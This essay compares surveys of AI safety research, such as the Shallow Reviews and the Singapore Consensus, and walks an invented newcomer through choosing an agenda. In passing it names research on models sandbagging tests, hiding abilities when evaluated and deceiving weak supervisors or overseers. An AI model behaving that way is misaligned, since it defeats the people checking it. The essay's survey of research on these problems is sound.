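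| AISafety.com map | The site's maintainers | Organisations, programmes and projects | The maintainers, with readers' suggestions | Whenever something changes | Which organisations exist? |
| CHAI postdoc's taxonomy | One researcher | The author's own knowledge | Readers, in the comments | Once | What topics does the field contain? |

### The two international reports

The International AI Safety Report gets far more checking than a shallow review. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A full draft then goes to the advisory panel, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from industry and civil society. More than 30 countries and international bodies, including China, India, the European Union and the United Nations, nominated members of the panel, though the published list does not name the United States. The panel gives only technical advice, and the writers decide what to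 do with it. The report makes no policy recommendations.

The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so these companies commented on an assessment of the risks of their own systems. The shallow reviews have the same conflict of interest when researchers check the entries on their own work. In both cases, avoiding the conflict would mean excluding the people who know most about the subject.

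Very little of the report is about research agendas. The section on technical safeguards and monitoring takes up about 12 of more than 140 pages, and most of the rest covers capabilities, risks and risk management. The report is more useful for understanding why people do the research. For example, Bengio and colleagues explain that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release. This helps readers understand why the shallow review's entries on situational awareness and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) matter.

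The Singapore Consensus is closer to the shallow reviews in subject, since it covers technical safety research and leaves out policy research. It came out of a conference in May 2026, whose participants came from 13 countries and included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and several governments' AI safety institutes. The writers based their draft on proposals in the International AI Safety Report and other documents about research priorities, then revised it several times after participants commented in writing and in person.

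Because one document draws on the other, their agreement about what matters is weak evidence that they are right. They also share contributors besides Bengio. Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann were both lead writers of the Consensus, and Casper was also in the writing group for the International Report, while Mindermann was a scientific adviser on it.

A survey with a hundred contributors can still get details wrong. In the Consensus, Bengio and colleagues repeatedly cite a paper on cooperation between rivals in AI safety as "Bucknall et al., 2005", presumably a slip for 2025. Ben Bucknall is among the contributors. The mistake is trivial and much less serious than the invented titles in the 2025 shallow review, but a far larger group of readers missed it.

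Unlearning shows the difference between setting priorities and listing agendas. Under biological and chemical security, the Consensus calls for methods that durably remove dangerous knowledge from models anyone can download, and for tests to confirm that nobody can easily train the knowledge back in. It doesn't estimate how many people are working on this. Arb Research's 2025 shallow review gives names, papers and a staffing estimate for unlearning, but it doesn't say whether the field needs more people. A newcomer would need both documents to learn whether the work is important and whom to ask about it.

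The Consensus also covers work that Arb Research leave out on purpose. Its four parts are risk assessment, development, control and societal resilience. The last, new in 2026, means preparing society for the failures and misuse that developers don't prevent, for example by patching software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Its list of contributors also helps with China, one of the shallow reviews' weakest areas. Four of the 14 steering committee members work at Chinese universities or research institutes, and the other contributors include researchers from Shanghai AI Lab, Tsinghua and Fudan.

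The Consensus uses "control" to mean monitoring any system after development and stepping in when necessary, while the shallow reviews usually use it only for work on untrusted models. A newcomer who missed this difference could think the field was far larger than it is.

A search for broad agreement also favours problems that many people already recognise. The shallow reviews include the tiny learning-theoretic agenda because somebody is working on it, whether or not many other researchers consider it a priority. This makes the reviews more useful to readers interested in unusual ideas, although some of those ideas will have few supporters because they are bad.

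Both international reports also contain claims about current AI that go out of date quickly, probably faster than a list of who works on unlearning would. In February 2026, the International Report described growing evidence that attackers were using AI in real cyberattacks. The problem looked much more urgent by July, when the Consensus reported that new models had abruptly raised the number of vulnerabilities people were finding in some critical software by over 1,000%.

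### Academic surveys, the map and the taxonomy

The "full stack" in the title of the academic survey on language models means everything from preparing the data to putting a finished model into use. Arb Research also link to *AI Alignment: A Contemporary Survey*, which has a broader subject. Other academic surveys cover a single agenda. For example, the unlearning entry lists *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, by Fazl Barez and colleagues, among its outputs, and also names Barez among its people. People who write single-agenda surveys usually know the subject better than shallow reviewers do and have more room to explain it, but they have a stake in it, and they rarely estimate how many people do the work or record which teams have given up.

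The AISafety.com map sorts its listings into 16 categories, including empirical research, conceptual research, governance, funding, newsletters and podcasts. It covers far more kinds of activity than the shallow reviews, and lists dozens of governance organisations, but it goes into far less depth. Most listings are an organisation's name and a sentence or two about it. The map also has a "graveyard" for projects that have ended.

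A listing shows that an organisation exists, but not that it is producing research. In March 2026 the map still listed Conjecture, Coordinal Research and Workshop Labs under empirical research, although Arb Research had described all three as active but without published safety work. Both could be right, since an organisation can be active without publishing. Someone considering a job at one of them would want to know both facts.

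The CHAI postdoc's taxonomy is shorter still, with 31 topics in eight groups and a line or so on each. The last group, which includes fairness and user interface design, is for work that the author thought was less closely associated with safety. The author warned that the list probably favoured the areas they knew best and asked readers for corrections. One reader copied the topics into a spreadsheet with empty columns, hoping that others would add useful pointers for each, which would have made it much more like a shallow review.

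Leech, who agreed to fund the whole 2026 edition of the shallow review, wrote on Manifund that there were now newer surveys of the same kind. He linked to an alignment landscape at termite.works and mentioned a forthcoming survey called "1000 Years of AI Safety". He welcomed them but didn't think any of them replaced the shallow review. As he pointed out, he ran the past editions, so he is hardly neutral, though neither he nor Arb Research will receive any of the money.

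### Looking up interpretability

A newcomer who wanted to learn about interpretability would come away from these surveys with very different things.

The CHAI taxonomy takes a minute to read and introduces some vocabulary, such as mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering a model's internal circuits) and eliciting latent knowledge (extracting what the model really believes). It puts unlearning in the same group, while Arb Research put it in their black-box section, and neither scheme is the standard one. The taxonomy has no names, papers or objections, so newcomers need another source to learn more.

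The map has no category for interpretability, so a newcomer would have to search for the word. The results include Anthropic, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that builds tools for decoding neural networks. They also include EleutherAI, which coordinates its projects mainly on a public chat server, and Neuronpedia, an open platform for examining models. The newcomer could join EleutherAI's server or try Neuronpedia the same day, but the map would not help them decide whether the research was likely to work.

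The Singapore Consensus sorts its summary of priorities by policy area, and the word "interpretability" does not appear in that summary. The closest priorities concern models that hide their abilities or misalignment when they can tell they are being tested, and ways to keep a model's written reasoning honest and readable. These are good reasons to look inside a model, but a reader has to know already that interpretability researchers are trying to do so.

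The 2025 shallow review has much more detail. Arb Research divide the subject into many agendas, including these:

| Agenda | What the researchers try to do | Estimated FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Work out a model's algorithm from its components | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding | Break internal activity into recognisable concepts | 50–100 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | Use simple tools on particular safety problems | 30–60 |
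| Extracting latent knowledge | Find out what a model knows but does not say | 20–40 |
| Lie and deception detectors | Catch a model that is lying | 10–50 |
| Model diffing | Find what changed when developers trained a model further | 10–30 |
| Causal abstractions | Check whether a network carries out a particular algorithm | 10–30 |

The entries also explain why someone might choose one agenda over another. Model diffing, for instance, is attractive because further training leaves most of a model almost unchanged, so researchers can focus on the small difference and use methods that would be impractical for the whole model.

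Readers need to be more careful with the lists of names. *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), from Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, lists ten people, including Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers. Neither is likely to be one of the 30 to 60 full-time workers. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, would be a much better person to look up.

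His paper *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, written with colleagues, is listed three times in the review, as an output of Google DeepMind, an output of pragmatic interpretability and a critique of reverse engineering. In another paper, a team at the company reports negative results for sparse autoencoders, the main tool of sparse coding, and says it is making research on them a lower priority. Arb Research list that paper as a critique of sparse coding, an agenda they say roughly everyone funds.

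Researchers seriously disagree about whether they need a full account of how a model works. One camp thinks only that would let people predict what the model will do in a new situation. The other doubts it is necessary and wants to use whatever tools help with existing problems, such as finding a model's hidden goals. The review contains all the evidence for this dispute, but it is spread over several entries, and a newcomer would have to put it together.

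### The case for an opinionated survey

In a comment on the 2023 edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, a reader proposed a survey that would do this work for newcomers. It would describe every agenda through one "lens", or way of looking at the whole field, and state the assumptions each agenda depends on, especially the cruxes, which are the points that would change people's minds if settled.

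The reader thought that alignment already had plenty of lenses but lacked convergence between the people who used them. Although many cruxes are hard to settle by experiment, the reader believed researchers could still do much better, because often nobody knew what the cruxes were. Two people might even be making the same claim in different words without realising it. A survey through one lens would make it easier to translate between them and to see which questions they needed to answer before they could agree.

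In a footnote to the same edition, Leech had quoted one possible lens from the writer Niplav, who suggested treating interpretability as the GiveDirectly of alignment. GiveDirectly is a charity that gives cash to poor people, and donors often use it as a benchmark for whether another charity would do more good with the same money. Niplav thought that interpretability was similarly tractable, likely to help in many scenarios and able to absorb a lot more people. Reviewers using this lens would ask whether a researcher would do more good in each agenda than in interpretability. Readers who doubted that interpretability would help much would then know which premise to dispute.

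The shallow reviews' "target case" label is a very small version of this idea, since it sorts many agendas by one question, how hard alignment will be. The label is only one word, so it leaves out why an agenda depends on the answer.

The reader who proposed the opinionated survey acknowledged that its writers would have to understand every agenda deeply, that some agendas would get much more space than others, and that its opinions would keep it from ever becoming the standard survey of the field. Larsen and Lifland's frank verdicts from a year earlier were much too quick to be what the reader had in mind.

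Another commenter estimated that it takes about 100 hours to state one disagreement clearly. At that rate, stating one disagreement with each of the 70 or so agendas in the 2025 review would take one person about 7,000 hours, or between three and four years of full-time work. At the $100 an hour that Leech quoted for the 2024 edition, this would cost about $700,000. Some of the agendas would also have changed or disappeared before the writer reached them.

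A survey of this kind could be much smaller, though. Covering ten agendas would take about 1,000 hours, or six months. Stating an agenda's assumptions may also be quicker than explaining its flaws, although it is hard to state the assumptions well without being able to explain the flaws. Interpretability would be a good place to start, since its main dispute is fairly clear and people on both sides have written about it.

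A third commenter liked the proposal and said they would have considered writing such a survey for their own use if the shallow review had not existed. Somebody replied that deep and shallow reviews serve very different purposes, so the existence of one was no reason to give up on the other. This seems right, since finding out who is working on lie detectors takes a nearly complete list, even one with a few mistakes, while deciding whether lie detectors could ever work takes a careful argument about a few papers and little knowledge of the rest of the field.

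Still, the exchange suggests that a shallow review could discourage a deeper one by making the field look already covered. One commenter's remark is weak evidence that this has happened. A shallow review could also encourage a deeper one, because a writer starting an opinionated survey of interpretability would now find most of the agendas, and many of the published objections, in one place.

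## How much do the reviews help newcomers?

The reviewers claim fairly little about how much the reviews help newcomers. When Leech asked for money for the 2024 edition, he wrote that the original goal was partly to help new researchers get oriented and "know their options". In the published edition, the reviewers promised only some of those options, along with the standing critiques, and Arb Research used almost the same words in 2025. A newcomer who reads a review should therefore learn what some people in the field are working on and how others have criticized it. The reviewers don't claim that this leads to a better choice of work or to a job.

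Neel Nanda expected much the same when he paid for the 2024 edition. He wrote on Leech's funding page that such collections help newcomers mostly by listing every area that might be worth thinking about, with key links. He put less value on the writers' views about which areas matter, unless the writers have excellent taste. Open Philanthropy's Putz described a broader aim for the grants programme that the review fitted into, including sharing knowledge and increasing the number of careers devoted to AI risk. A review clearly shares knowledge, but it is much harder to show that one has led anyone into a career.

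Nobody appears to have measured how much reading a review helps newcomers, or to have surveyed people on courses and fellowships about whether one helped them. Course organisers could easily test this by sending the review to half of their participants, then asking everyone a month later which agendas interested them and what the main objection to each was. Until somebody does this, the evidence is testimony, much of it from people who are not newcomers.

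### Funders and career advisers

The funders' statements are the weakest evidence. Putz called the overview a valuable reference, "especially for newcomers", but gave no example of a newcomer it had helped. Nanda said Leech had convinced him that the 2023 post got enough traffic to be worth updating, but neither gave a figure, and traffic doesn't show that readers learned anything. Leech also quoted Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, as saying that the 2023 edition did a pretty good job and that posts like it should come out every few months. All three know the field well, so their opinions carry some weight, but Habryka was judging the survey itself, and Putz and Nanda were saying that a survey like this ought to help beginners.

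Leech also claimed in the same request that the 2023 edition was "a standard intro resource" at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Two pages on the organisation's website give different impressions of whether it was.

The first page supports Leech's claim. 80,000 Hours' *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?* (June 2025) lists 67 resources, chosen to highlight what the organisation's advisers most commonly recommend. The shallow review is second of the eight under "Overviews", after AISafety.com. The list isn't described as a ranking, so the position may mean nothing, but the advisers evidently do recommend the review. Leech made his claim in 2024, so the list can't show whether it was already true then.

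The second page, *AI safety technical research*, is 80,000 Hours' main guide to the career, and its reading lists don't include the review. Its top recommendations are a course on alignment, a collection of podcast episodes and a step-by-step career guide by Charlie Rogers-Smith. For readers who want to get oriented, it suggests the AI safety starter pack. Parts of the guide date from 2023 or earlier, which might explain the omission, but it uses Coefficient Giving's new name, so someone has edited it since. "A standard resource" fairly describes how the advisers treat the review, but someone who read only the main guide would not learn about it.

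One adviser "highly" recommended the review in *AMA*, a July 2025 thread in which career advisers answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. A computer science undergraduate had asked how much maths, machine learning and programming they needed, and how to succeed while mostly teaching themselves. The adviser suggested using the review to get a broad overview and to see which agendas excited the student and matched their potential skills. In the same reply, the adviser mentioned having made a list of resources for learning technical AI safety. That is probably the 80,000 Hours list, in which case the two recommendations partly reflect the same person's opinion.

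Not every adviser in the thread recommended the review. One from Successif, which helps experienced professionals move into AI work, gave an engineering student a list of seven things to read that didn't include it.

The recommendations are also less independent of the reviews' funders than they look. 80,000 Hours names Coefficient Giving as its largest funder, and Coefficient Giving also helped pay for the 2024 and 2025 reviews. There is no sign that Coefficient Giving asked anyone to recommend the reviews. But the people who fund and recommend them already share a view of which research matters, so they would probably like a list that reflects it.

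### What readers say

Comments under the reviews are mostly grateful. One reader of the 2025 edition wrote that every year it helps them understand the field's layout a bit better, but they also offered help from alumni of PIBBSS, a research fellowship, so they were probably not a beginner. A reader of *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* had pointed a number of people to the previous edition and thought a new one was valuable because the field was changing so quickly. This is good evidence that people pass the reviews on, but we don't know what the recipients did with them.

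The most enthusiastic comment came from the unfunded game theorist who asked to be added to the 2024 spreadsheet. They had recently moved into technical alignment and called having the whole field in one place "game-changing". They also thought the reviewers had left out almost nothing, though other readers of the same post reported missing work. Newcomers can say that a list made the field feel comprehensible, but they don't know the field well enough to judge whether the list is complete.

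Comments are weak evidence of how much the reviews help newcomers, because people who gave up after two screens presumably didn't leave one. Votes are also weak evidence, because forum regulars cast most of them. The 2025 edition had 191 points on LessWrong, and Leech's separate essay of opinions had 248. Those voters may have liked his judgements more than his list, but Nanda could still be right about what beginners need.

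### A newcomer's diary

The best record of someone using the reviews is a series of LessWrong posts by TristanTrim, a very suitable reader who was finishing a computer science degree and wanted to work on alignment. In *TT Self Study Journal # 1*, from June 2025, they planned to survey research agendas, study maths, do some small projects with language models and find a role by November.

TristanTrim asked for advice in *AMA* that July. An adviser asked whether their ideas resembled any agendas people were already exploring, and whether they had talked to those people. By 23 July, the 2024 shallow review was the only item under "Read" in TristanTrim's goals for the next stretch of study.

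TristanTrim (2025) reported in *TT Self Study Journal # 4* that they had started to skim one of the reviews but "didn't really engage", and then got busy. They still thought it might be useful for an article they wanted to write about alignment terminology.

It would be unfair to blame the review for this, because TristanTrim had a final exam in the same period and also didn't practise linear algebra or start a planned course on transformers (the design behind most language models). They did spend more than five and a half hours applying to SPAR, a programme that matches newcomers with research mentors, and were impressed by its researchers and projects. Like the review, SPAR's list of projects gave them options to read through, but it came with an application form and questions to answer.

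The 2025 edition helped slightly more. In *TT Self Study Journal 6*, from February 2026, TristanTrim wrote that they were "generally interested in everything in 'White-box' and 'Theory'", two of that edition's main headings. This comes just before the log for 18 December, so they probably wrote it within hours of the review's publication. They had used the categories to find the areas that suited them, which is roughly what the reviewers mean by helping people orient.

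But TristanTrim had much the same interests before opening a review. The first journal already listed sparse autoencoders, which are white-box work, and agent foundations, which is theory. The review gave TristanTrim headings to look under, but it didn't narrow the choice much, since the white-box section alone contains at least half a dozen agendas. TristanTrim doesn't mention choosing one of them in the journal. After almost seven weeks of holidays and distractions, they decided to stop reading articles for a while, because they kept spending their time analysing and responding to them.

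One diary can't show what usually happens, but unlike a thank-you comment, it records what a reader did after opening the review, including the times when they did very little.

### Does the length mislead people?

The 2024 reviewers replied to the complaint about their review's length by warning that activity is not the same as progress, and added that "you have to consider whether it actually helps". This is true, but it leaves that judgement, which is the hardest part, to the reader, and newcomers are the least able to make it.

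Some entries help readers judge what an agenda's work achieves. The 2024 entry on evals estimates that more than 100 people work on them full-time. Under the problems this work could help solve, the reviewers wrote "none; a barometer for risk". In other words, one of the busiest agendas measures the danger without directly reducing it. A newcomer who skims the entry could miss this and notice only the many papers. The 2025 post has more than twice as many links and doesn't open with the warning about activity, so newcomers who start there are more likely to be misled by the volume of work.

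### Telling good work from bad

The warning is even less useful for comparing agendas, because it applies equally to all of them. A beginner who knows that activity isn't progress still can't tell which of two entries describes the more promising work. The 2024 reviewers offered no help with this beyond a link to one researcher's opinion of the year's best work. By Nanda's standard, they were right not to judge the agendas themselves, since people who spend an hour on a subject outside their specialism are unlikely to have excellent taste in it.

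The 2024 review lists some guides by people who know the subjects better than its compilers do. Its entry on interpretability includes Nanda's "extremely Opinionated" annotated reading list and a list of more than 45 project ideas. The entry on evals includes a starter guide and another opinionated reading list. These may be the most useful links in the review for a beginner, who could get a specialist's judgement from them in an afternoon.

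The guides are hard to find in the reviews because they are mixed in with the research papers. 80,000 Hours sorts its links by what a beginner might do with them, so it puts the 45 project ideas in a section on projects to try. It lists Anthropic's recommended research directions among its eight overviews, whereas the 2025 review lists them as one of 21 outputs in Anthropic's profile. The reviewers could make the guides easier to find by marking them in each entry, without ranking any research.

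### Entries written for people who already know

The 2024 entry on sparse coding begins by describing how researchers "decompose the polysemantic activations of the residual stream into a sparse linear combination" of features. The residual stream is the running set of numbers that a language model passes from one layer to the next. "Polysemantic" means that one part of it may respond to several unrelated ideas. The researchers try to rewrite those numbers as a sum of a few parts that each mean one thing. Only a reader who already knows how a transformer works could get all this from the sentence. TristanTrim, who had a computer science degree and had spent six months trying to get into the field, admitted in the log for 18 December to being unsure about the shape of the residual stream.

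The critiques can be just as hard to use. The 2024 review lists those of evals as "Hubinger, Hubinger, Shovelain & Mckernon, Jozdien, Casper". A specialist may remember what each of them argued, but a newcomer has to open five links to learn what the objections are. This matters more than a little jargon in a summary, because the reviewers specifically promise to help new researchers know the standing critiques.

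Arb Research did better in parts of the 2025 edition. Their entry on sandbagging explains the main objection, that researchers attribute human traits to models that are only playing along with a contrived test. Their website also briefly explains each of davidad's problems, which the entries only name. But the list of critiques of iterative alignment still begins with unexplained names, "Bellot, Alfour, STACK".

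Readers can get unclear wording changed by asking. When a reader of the 2024 edition suggested spelling out the acronym for the International Math Olympiad, the reviewers did so. But this was a small change, and a beginner who doesn't understand half of an entry may not feel able to ask about all of it.

### Choosing from what already exists

A newcomer who picks a research agenda from a review will pick one that already exists. The adviser who recommended the review to the undergraduate suggested using it in roughly this way. Arb Research admit that they mostly capture work on well-defined problems, and 80,000 Hours points out that a lot of relevant research, particularly in universities, isn't labelled "safety". So the list leaves out both the vaguest ideas and some of the most conventional academic work, and the caveat that activity isn't progress doesn't correct for this.

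How much harm a review does depends on what the newcomer would have read instead. The 80,000 Hours list names nine organisations, and the career guide says the top three companies for experimental safety research are probably Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. A reader of the 2024 review also learns about Simplex, an attempt to understand models using computational mechanics, a branch of physics and mathematics. The reviewers named two people for it. Compared with the obvious alternatives, the reviews probably widen newcomers' choices.

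A list of existing work is also useful to someone who doesn't want to join any of it. TristanTrim had several ideas that they thought nobody else was working on. The adviser asked whether any existing agendas resembled these ideas, and TristanTrim needed to find out what those agendas were to answer.

The reviews help much less with getting started. Matching an agenda to one's skills, as the adviser suggested, is difficult when the entries don't list the skills the work requires. The closest they come is a label for the broad approach, which at least separates engineering from mathematics. 80,000 Hours gives much more concrete tests, such as a quote from Google DeepMind's safety team that they would probably interview an engineer who shared their interests and could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. Under the 2025 review, one reader posted eight links to ways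 of getting involved that don't require admission to a programme, including volunteer work and EleutherAI's open research community.

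## How can a newcomer use a review to choose a direction?

A newcomer can save time by checking every agenda in the 2025 review quickly, then looking closely at the few that remain. Reading all 70 or so entries at five minutes each would take almost six hours, and a newcomer could rule out many of them from the headings alone.

Mara, an invented reader, is a software engineer who has spent three years building online consultation tools for town councils. She writes Python, has once fine-tuned a small language model on her own data, and remembers little of her university maths. She has ten hours a week to spare. It is December 2026, so the latest published edition is a year old.

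### From 70 agendas to three

Mara starts with the category headings, because they let her rule out the most research with the least reading. She rules out "Theory" and "Safety by construction" because she would have to relearn the mathematics they rely on. Most white-box research would require her to study the inside of a transformer first, so she leaves it for later. She skips evals because she would rather change how models behave than measure it. That leaves "Black-box safety", "Make AI solve it" and "Multi-agent first", which have about 36 entries between them.

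Someone who starts with a particular worry could use the website's index of problems instead. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists only four agendas under the problem of treating everyone fairly while preventing a catastrophe, and all four are in "Multi-agent first". The index is less useful for a common worry such as AI deceiving its supervisors, because it lists 26 agendas for that problem.

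Next, a newcomer can shortlist agendas by their skills and by how hard they think alignment will be. Their skills limit what they can do in the next few months, and their view of the difficulty affects which work seems worth doing. 80,000 Hours distinguishes research leads, who propose projects and set the direction, from contributors, who carry out the research. Many contributors to empirical work are software engineers, so Mara looks for agendas where she could start by writing code.

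She reads only the one-sentence summaries and picks one agenda under each heading to compare different kinds of work. She chooses unlearning from black-box safety and, from "Make AI solve it", weak-to-strong generalization, which means using weaker models to supervise stronger ones. Her third choice, "Aligned to who?", is closest to her day job and covers technical ways to account for people's many different values, cultures and communities.

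Of these three agendas, only unlearning has its approach and target case labelled in the post. The website's page on the second agenda, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025), labels its approach "engineering" and its target case "average case". The post lists two critiques that the page leaves out, so both are worth reading.

Mara expects alignment to be fairly hard, so the "average case" label counts slightly against weak-to-strong generalization. She shouldn't give the label much weight, though, because part of the agenda is finding out where weak supervision fails, and that would be useful even to someone who was sure it would fail.

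### Should she choose the least crowded one?

Mara could now skip the remaining steps and choose the agenda with the fewest people working on it. A reasonable argument for this is that the first people to work on a problem tend to take the easiest parts, so each extra person achieves less than the one before.

In a simple model, total progress on an agenda is *k* ln *n*, where *n* is the number of people working on it and *k* reflects how important the problem is and how easy it is to make progress on. One more person then adds about *k*/*n*. If two agendas have the same *k*, a newcomer contributes about ten times as much to one with 5 people as to one with 50.

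But Mara can't tell which of her three directions has the fewest people. Arb Research estimate 2 to 20 FTEs for weak-to-strong generalization, 5 to 15 for "Aligned to who?" and 10 to 50 for unlearning. These are rough guesses from public information, and the ranges overlap so much that weak-to-strong generalization could have the fewest people of the three or the most. Its range alone makes its *k*/*n* uncertain by a factor of ten.

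She might try to rescue the idea by checking how much each agenda produces for its size. Dividing the number of listed outputs by the highest and lowest staffing estimates gives these ranges:

| Agenda | Outputs | Estimated FTEs | Outputs per FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong generalization | 4 | 2–20 | 0.2–2 |
| Unlearning | 18 | 10–50 | 0.36–1.8 |
| Aligned to who? | 9 | 5–15 | 0.6–1.8 |

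The ranges for all three agendas include 0.6 to 1.8, so the calculation can't rank them. The number of outputs is uncertain too. Yucheng Zhou, Jianbing Shen and Yu Cheng wrote *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-capabilities*, but Arb Research put it under a different agenda. Adding it to the four would change the first range to 0.25–2.5. Even an exact ratio would count a minor paper and a major one equally.

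The argument for small fields assumes that *k* is the same everywhere. Better staffing estimates wouldn't test that assumption, because they don't show why an agenda is small. Experienced researchers may have looked at it and not seen how to make progress, or an earlier group may have taken the easy results and left. In either case *k*, or what remains of it, is low, and the shortage of people is a warning. But an agenda may also be small because it is new or unfashionable, or because few people have the right skills, and then it may be an opportunity.

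An agenda can also look emptier than it is if the reader judges its importance by a broad question but counts only the people listed under that agenda. For example, Arb Research's estimate of 5 to 15 people working on whose values AI should follow can look very low for such a large question. The same category includes three closely related agendas, on human practices and institutions, the social contract, and what to align besides individual AIs. Together, the four agendas have an estimated 20 to 40 people, with some double counting because a few people appear in more than one entry. That total still excludes political theorists and organisers of citizens' assemblies who work on similar questions without calling it AI safety.

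Unlearning has the same problem. If the aim is to stop models from having dangerous knowledge, people who filter training data are working on it too, and so are people trying to make openly downloadable models hard to misuse. Including those two agendas raises the estimate from 10–50 to 30–200.

Beginners also need someone to teach them, which is another reason not to look for the agenda with the fewest researchers. An agenda with two full-time workers may have nobody free to supervise a third. An experienced researcher with their own ideas could do very well there, but Mara should use the staffing estimates mainly to check that there are people to ask for help.

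### From three to one

Mara reads each theory of change before the critiques, because it is hard to judge an objection without knowing which step it disputes. The theory for weak-to-strong generalization has three steps. First, researchers find techniques for supervising more capable models that work better than RLHF. Next, they track whether those techniques fail as models improve. Finally, they keep stronger systems aligned by amplifying the weak supervision and measuring where it fails.

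Mara can tell from the title alone that one of the two critiques, *Super(ficial)-alignment: Strong Models May Deceive Weak Models in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, challenges the third step. Arb Research list another objection, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, as an output of this agenda but as a critique of a neighbouring one, so it helps to check the critiques of related agendas too.

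That doesn't work for "Aligned to who?", because none of the six agendas in its category has any critiques listed. The agenda's theory of change is also vague. Arb Research says it would "somehow" use democratic, pluralist and context-sensitive principles to guide AI development throughout, instead of as an afterthought late in training, but doesn't give a mechanism. Mara would have to look for objections herself or ask a researcher.

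According to the one critique listed for unlearning, existing tests are inconclusive. This is useful to a newcomer looking for a project, because it identifies a need for better tests.

The next step is to open two or three outputs for each agenda, because a summary can't show what the daily work is like. Opening them also reveals wrong titles and dead links. In *Advice for entering AI safety research*, a PhD student in computer science recommends starting on a new field with survey papers and then reading deeply about one topic. For unlearning, Mara could begin with *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, then look at OpenUnlearning, a software framework by Vineeth Dorna and colleagues, and at a paper on whether unlearning can be reversed.

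Several outputs for "Aligned to who?" are frameworks or research agendas, which give an engineer less to build on. The clearest exception is a dataset by Lily Hong Zhang and colleagues for studying how to align models with a wider range of preferences. Someone with Mara's background might reasonably start with it.

Mara then has to search for newer work, because the 2025 edition stops at 30 November 2025. *My AI safety independent research engineer path so far* warns that a project can become outdated within weeks if a group at Google or OpenAI runs similar experiments. She can use Google Scholar to find later papers that cite the ones she has opened, and then check what their authors have published since. This takes about an hour and could keep her from working for two months on a question somebody has already answered.

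A newcomer should also search beyond the forums. The PhD student thinks that people who read only what is on the Alignment Forum, or what its users discuss, are much too parochial.

Mara also needs to check that people are still working on the agenda. Looking up individual researchers works better than looking up teams, but the names in an entry may not show who is active. Arb Research lists Joshua Engels, Nora Belrose and David D. Baek under weak-to-strong generalization. Engels and Baek co-wrote one of the entry's four papers, but Belrose wrote none of them. In *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, all three appear under interpretability. They may have several interests, or have moved on. Before writing to any of them, Mara should check what they have published in the past six months. She should also consider the researchers who wrote the other three papers.

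Mara chooses unlearning because it has a survey of open problems, software she can run and a specific objection she can investigate. These are good reasons for her to start there, but they don't show that unlearning matters more than the other two directions. A political scientist with the same shortlist might well choose "Aligned to who?", and someone more interested in how models learn from one another might choose weak-to-strong generalization.

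### A first project

Mara could write to a researcher now, but she will have more to say if she tries a small project first. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, suggests two kinds of project for software engineers in its *SWE AI safety project guide*. One is to fix two to five beginner-friendly problems in a tool that safety researchers use. The other is to reproduce one interesting finding from a paper and add a small change.

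She could do the second by making a small model unlearn some harmless facts, such as the plots of a few novels, and then testing how much of that knowledge returns with further training. For her small change, she might use a different model from the one in the paper. BlueDot suggests four hours a day for five days as an example routine, which would take two weeks of Mara's spare time.

Advice on project length varies. *Do not try to write your first research publication as a...*, by a facilitator of BlueDot's technical course, says that a project done alone should last no more than one or two weeks. *My AI safety independent research engineer path so far* recommends one or two months, but for projects that senior researchers or the community have approved. These recommendations are compatible, since a longer project wastes more of a beginner's time if the question is bad, and so needs someone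 experienced to check the question first.

Before she starts, Mara can use a check from *So you want to work on technical AI safety*. A researcher should be able to explain how today's experiment helps the project, and how the project helps the wider agenda. Mara's experiment would show whether one test of unlearning can be trusted. Developers could use better tests to find out which methods really remove dangerous knowledge, and removing it makes a model safer to release. If she couldn't explain these steps, she would probably be wasting her time.

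Afterwards she can write to a researcher, sharing her result and asking a specific question. According to *Advice for entering AI safety research*, researchers are often happy to talk about their work and what should come next, but newcomers should expect few replies from well-known people. The outputs are also a better source of names here than the list of people. For example, Dorna, the first author of OpenUnlearning, would be an obvious person to ask about the software but is not among the 16 names in the unlearning entry.

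### Starting from a mentor or a problem

Some people who advise beginners would skip much of this procedure. The BlueDot facilitator, for example, argues that newcomers shouldn't choose the research problem for their first paper. A good problem has to be important and solvable, and nobody expects a junior researcher to be able to recognise one. The facilitator recommends joining a part-time programme such as SPAR, where a senior scientist suggests the problem and a small team works on it.

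The facilitator estimates that a typical paper at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, takes three people 15 to 20 hours a week each for about four months, plus a few hours a week from a senior scientist. One person would need about six months of full-time work to do the same, or around two years at Mara's ten hours a week.

The facilitator also points out that papers with one or two authors are very rare at NeurIPS. This is weaker evidence because it doesn't show how many people tried to write a paper alone and failed. But the workload estimate is a strong argument against a solo paper, even if it is too high by half.

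On this view, writing to a senior scientist is also usually worse than joining a programme. The scientist might give a beginner one to three hours a week, and the beginner would have no teammates to share the work or supply missing skills. The PhD student agrees that mentorship is key and thinks it is probably good to work on other people's ideas at first. In their experience, it works best to join a project the mentor is also actively working on, but such openings are rare.

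*How to be an AI safety research engineer* instead recommends choosing a problem first, because the skills people need depend on the problems they want to solve. That would reverse Mara's second step, where she let her skills narrow the list. Which order is better depends mostly on how much time a newcomer has. The guide estimates that retraining and finding a job takes about a year, and someone with a year can choose a problem and then learn what it requires. Mara has a few evenings a week and wants to begin soon, so it makes sense for her to start with what she can already do.

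The writer also tells newcomers to begin by getting a good overview of the different agendas, and to talk directly to people who have problems they want solved. A newcomer following this advice can still use a review, but only as a starting point.

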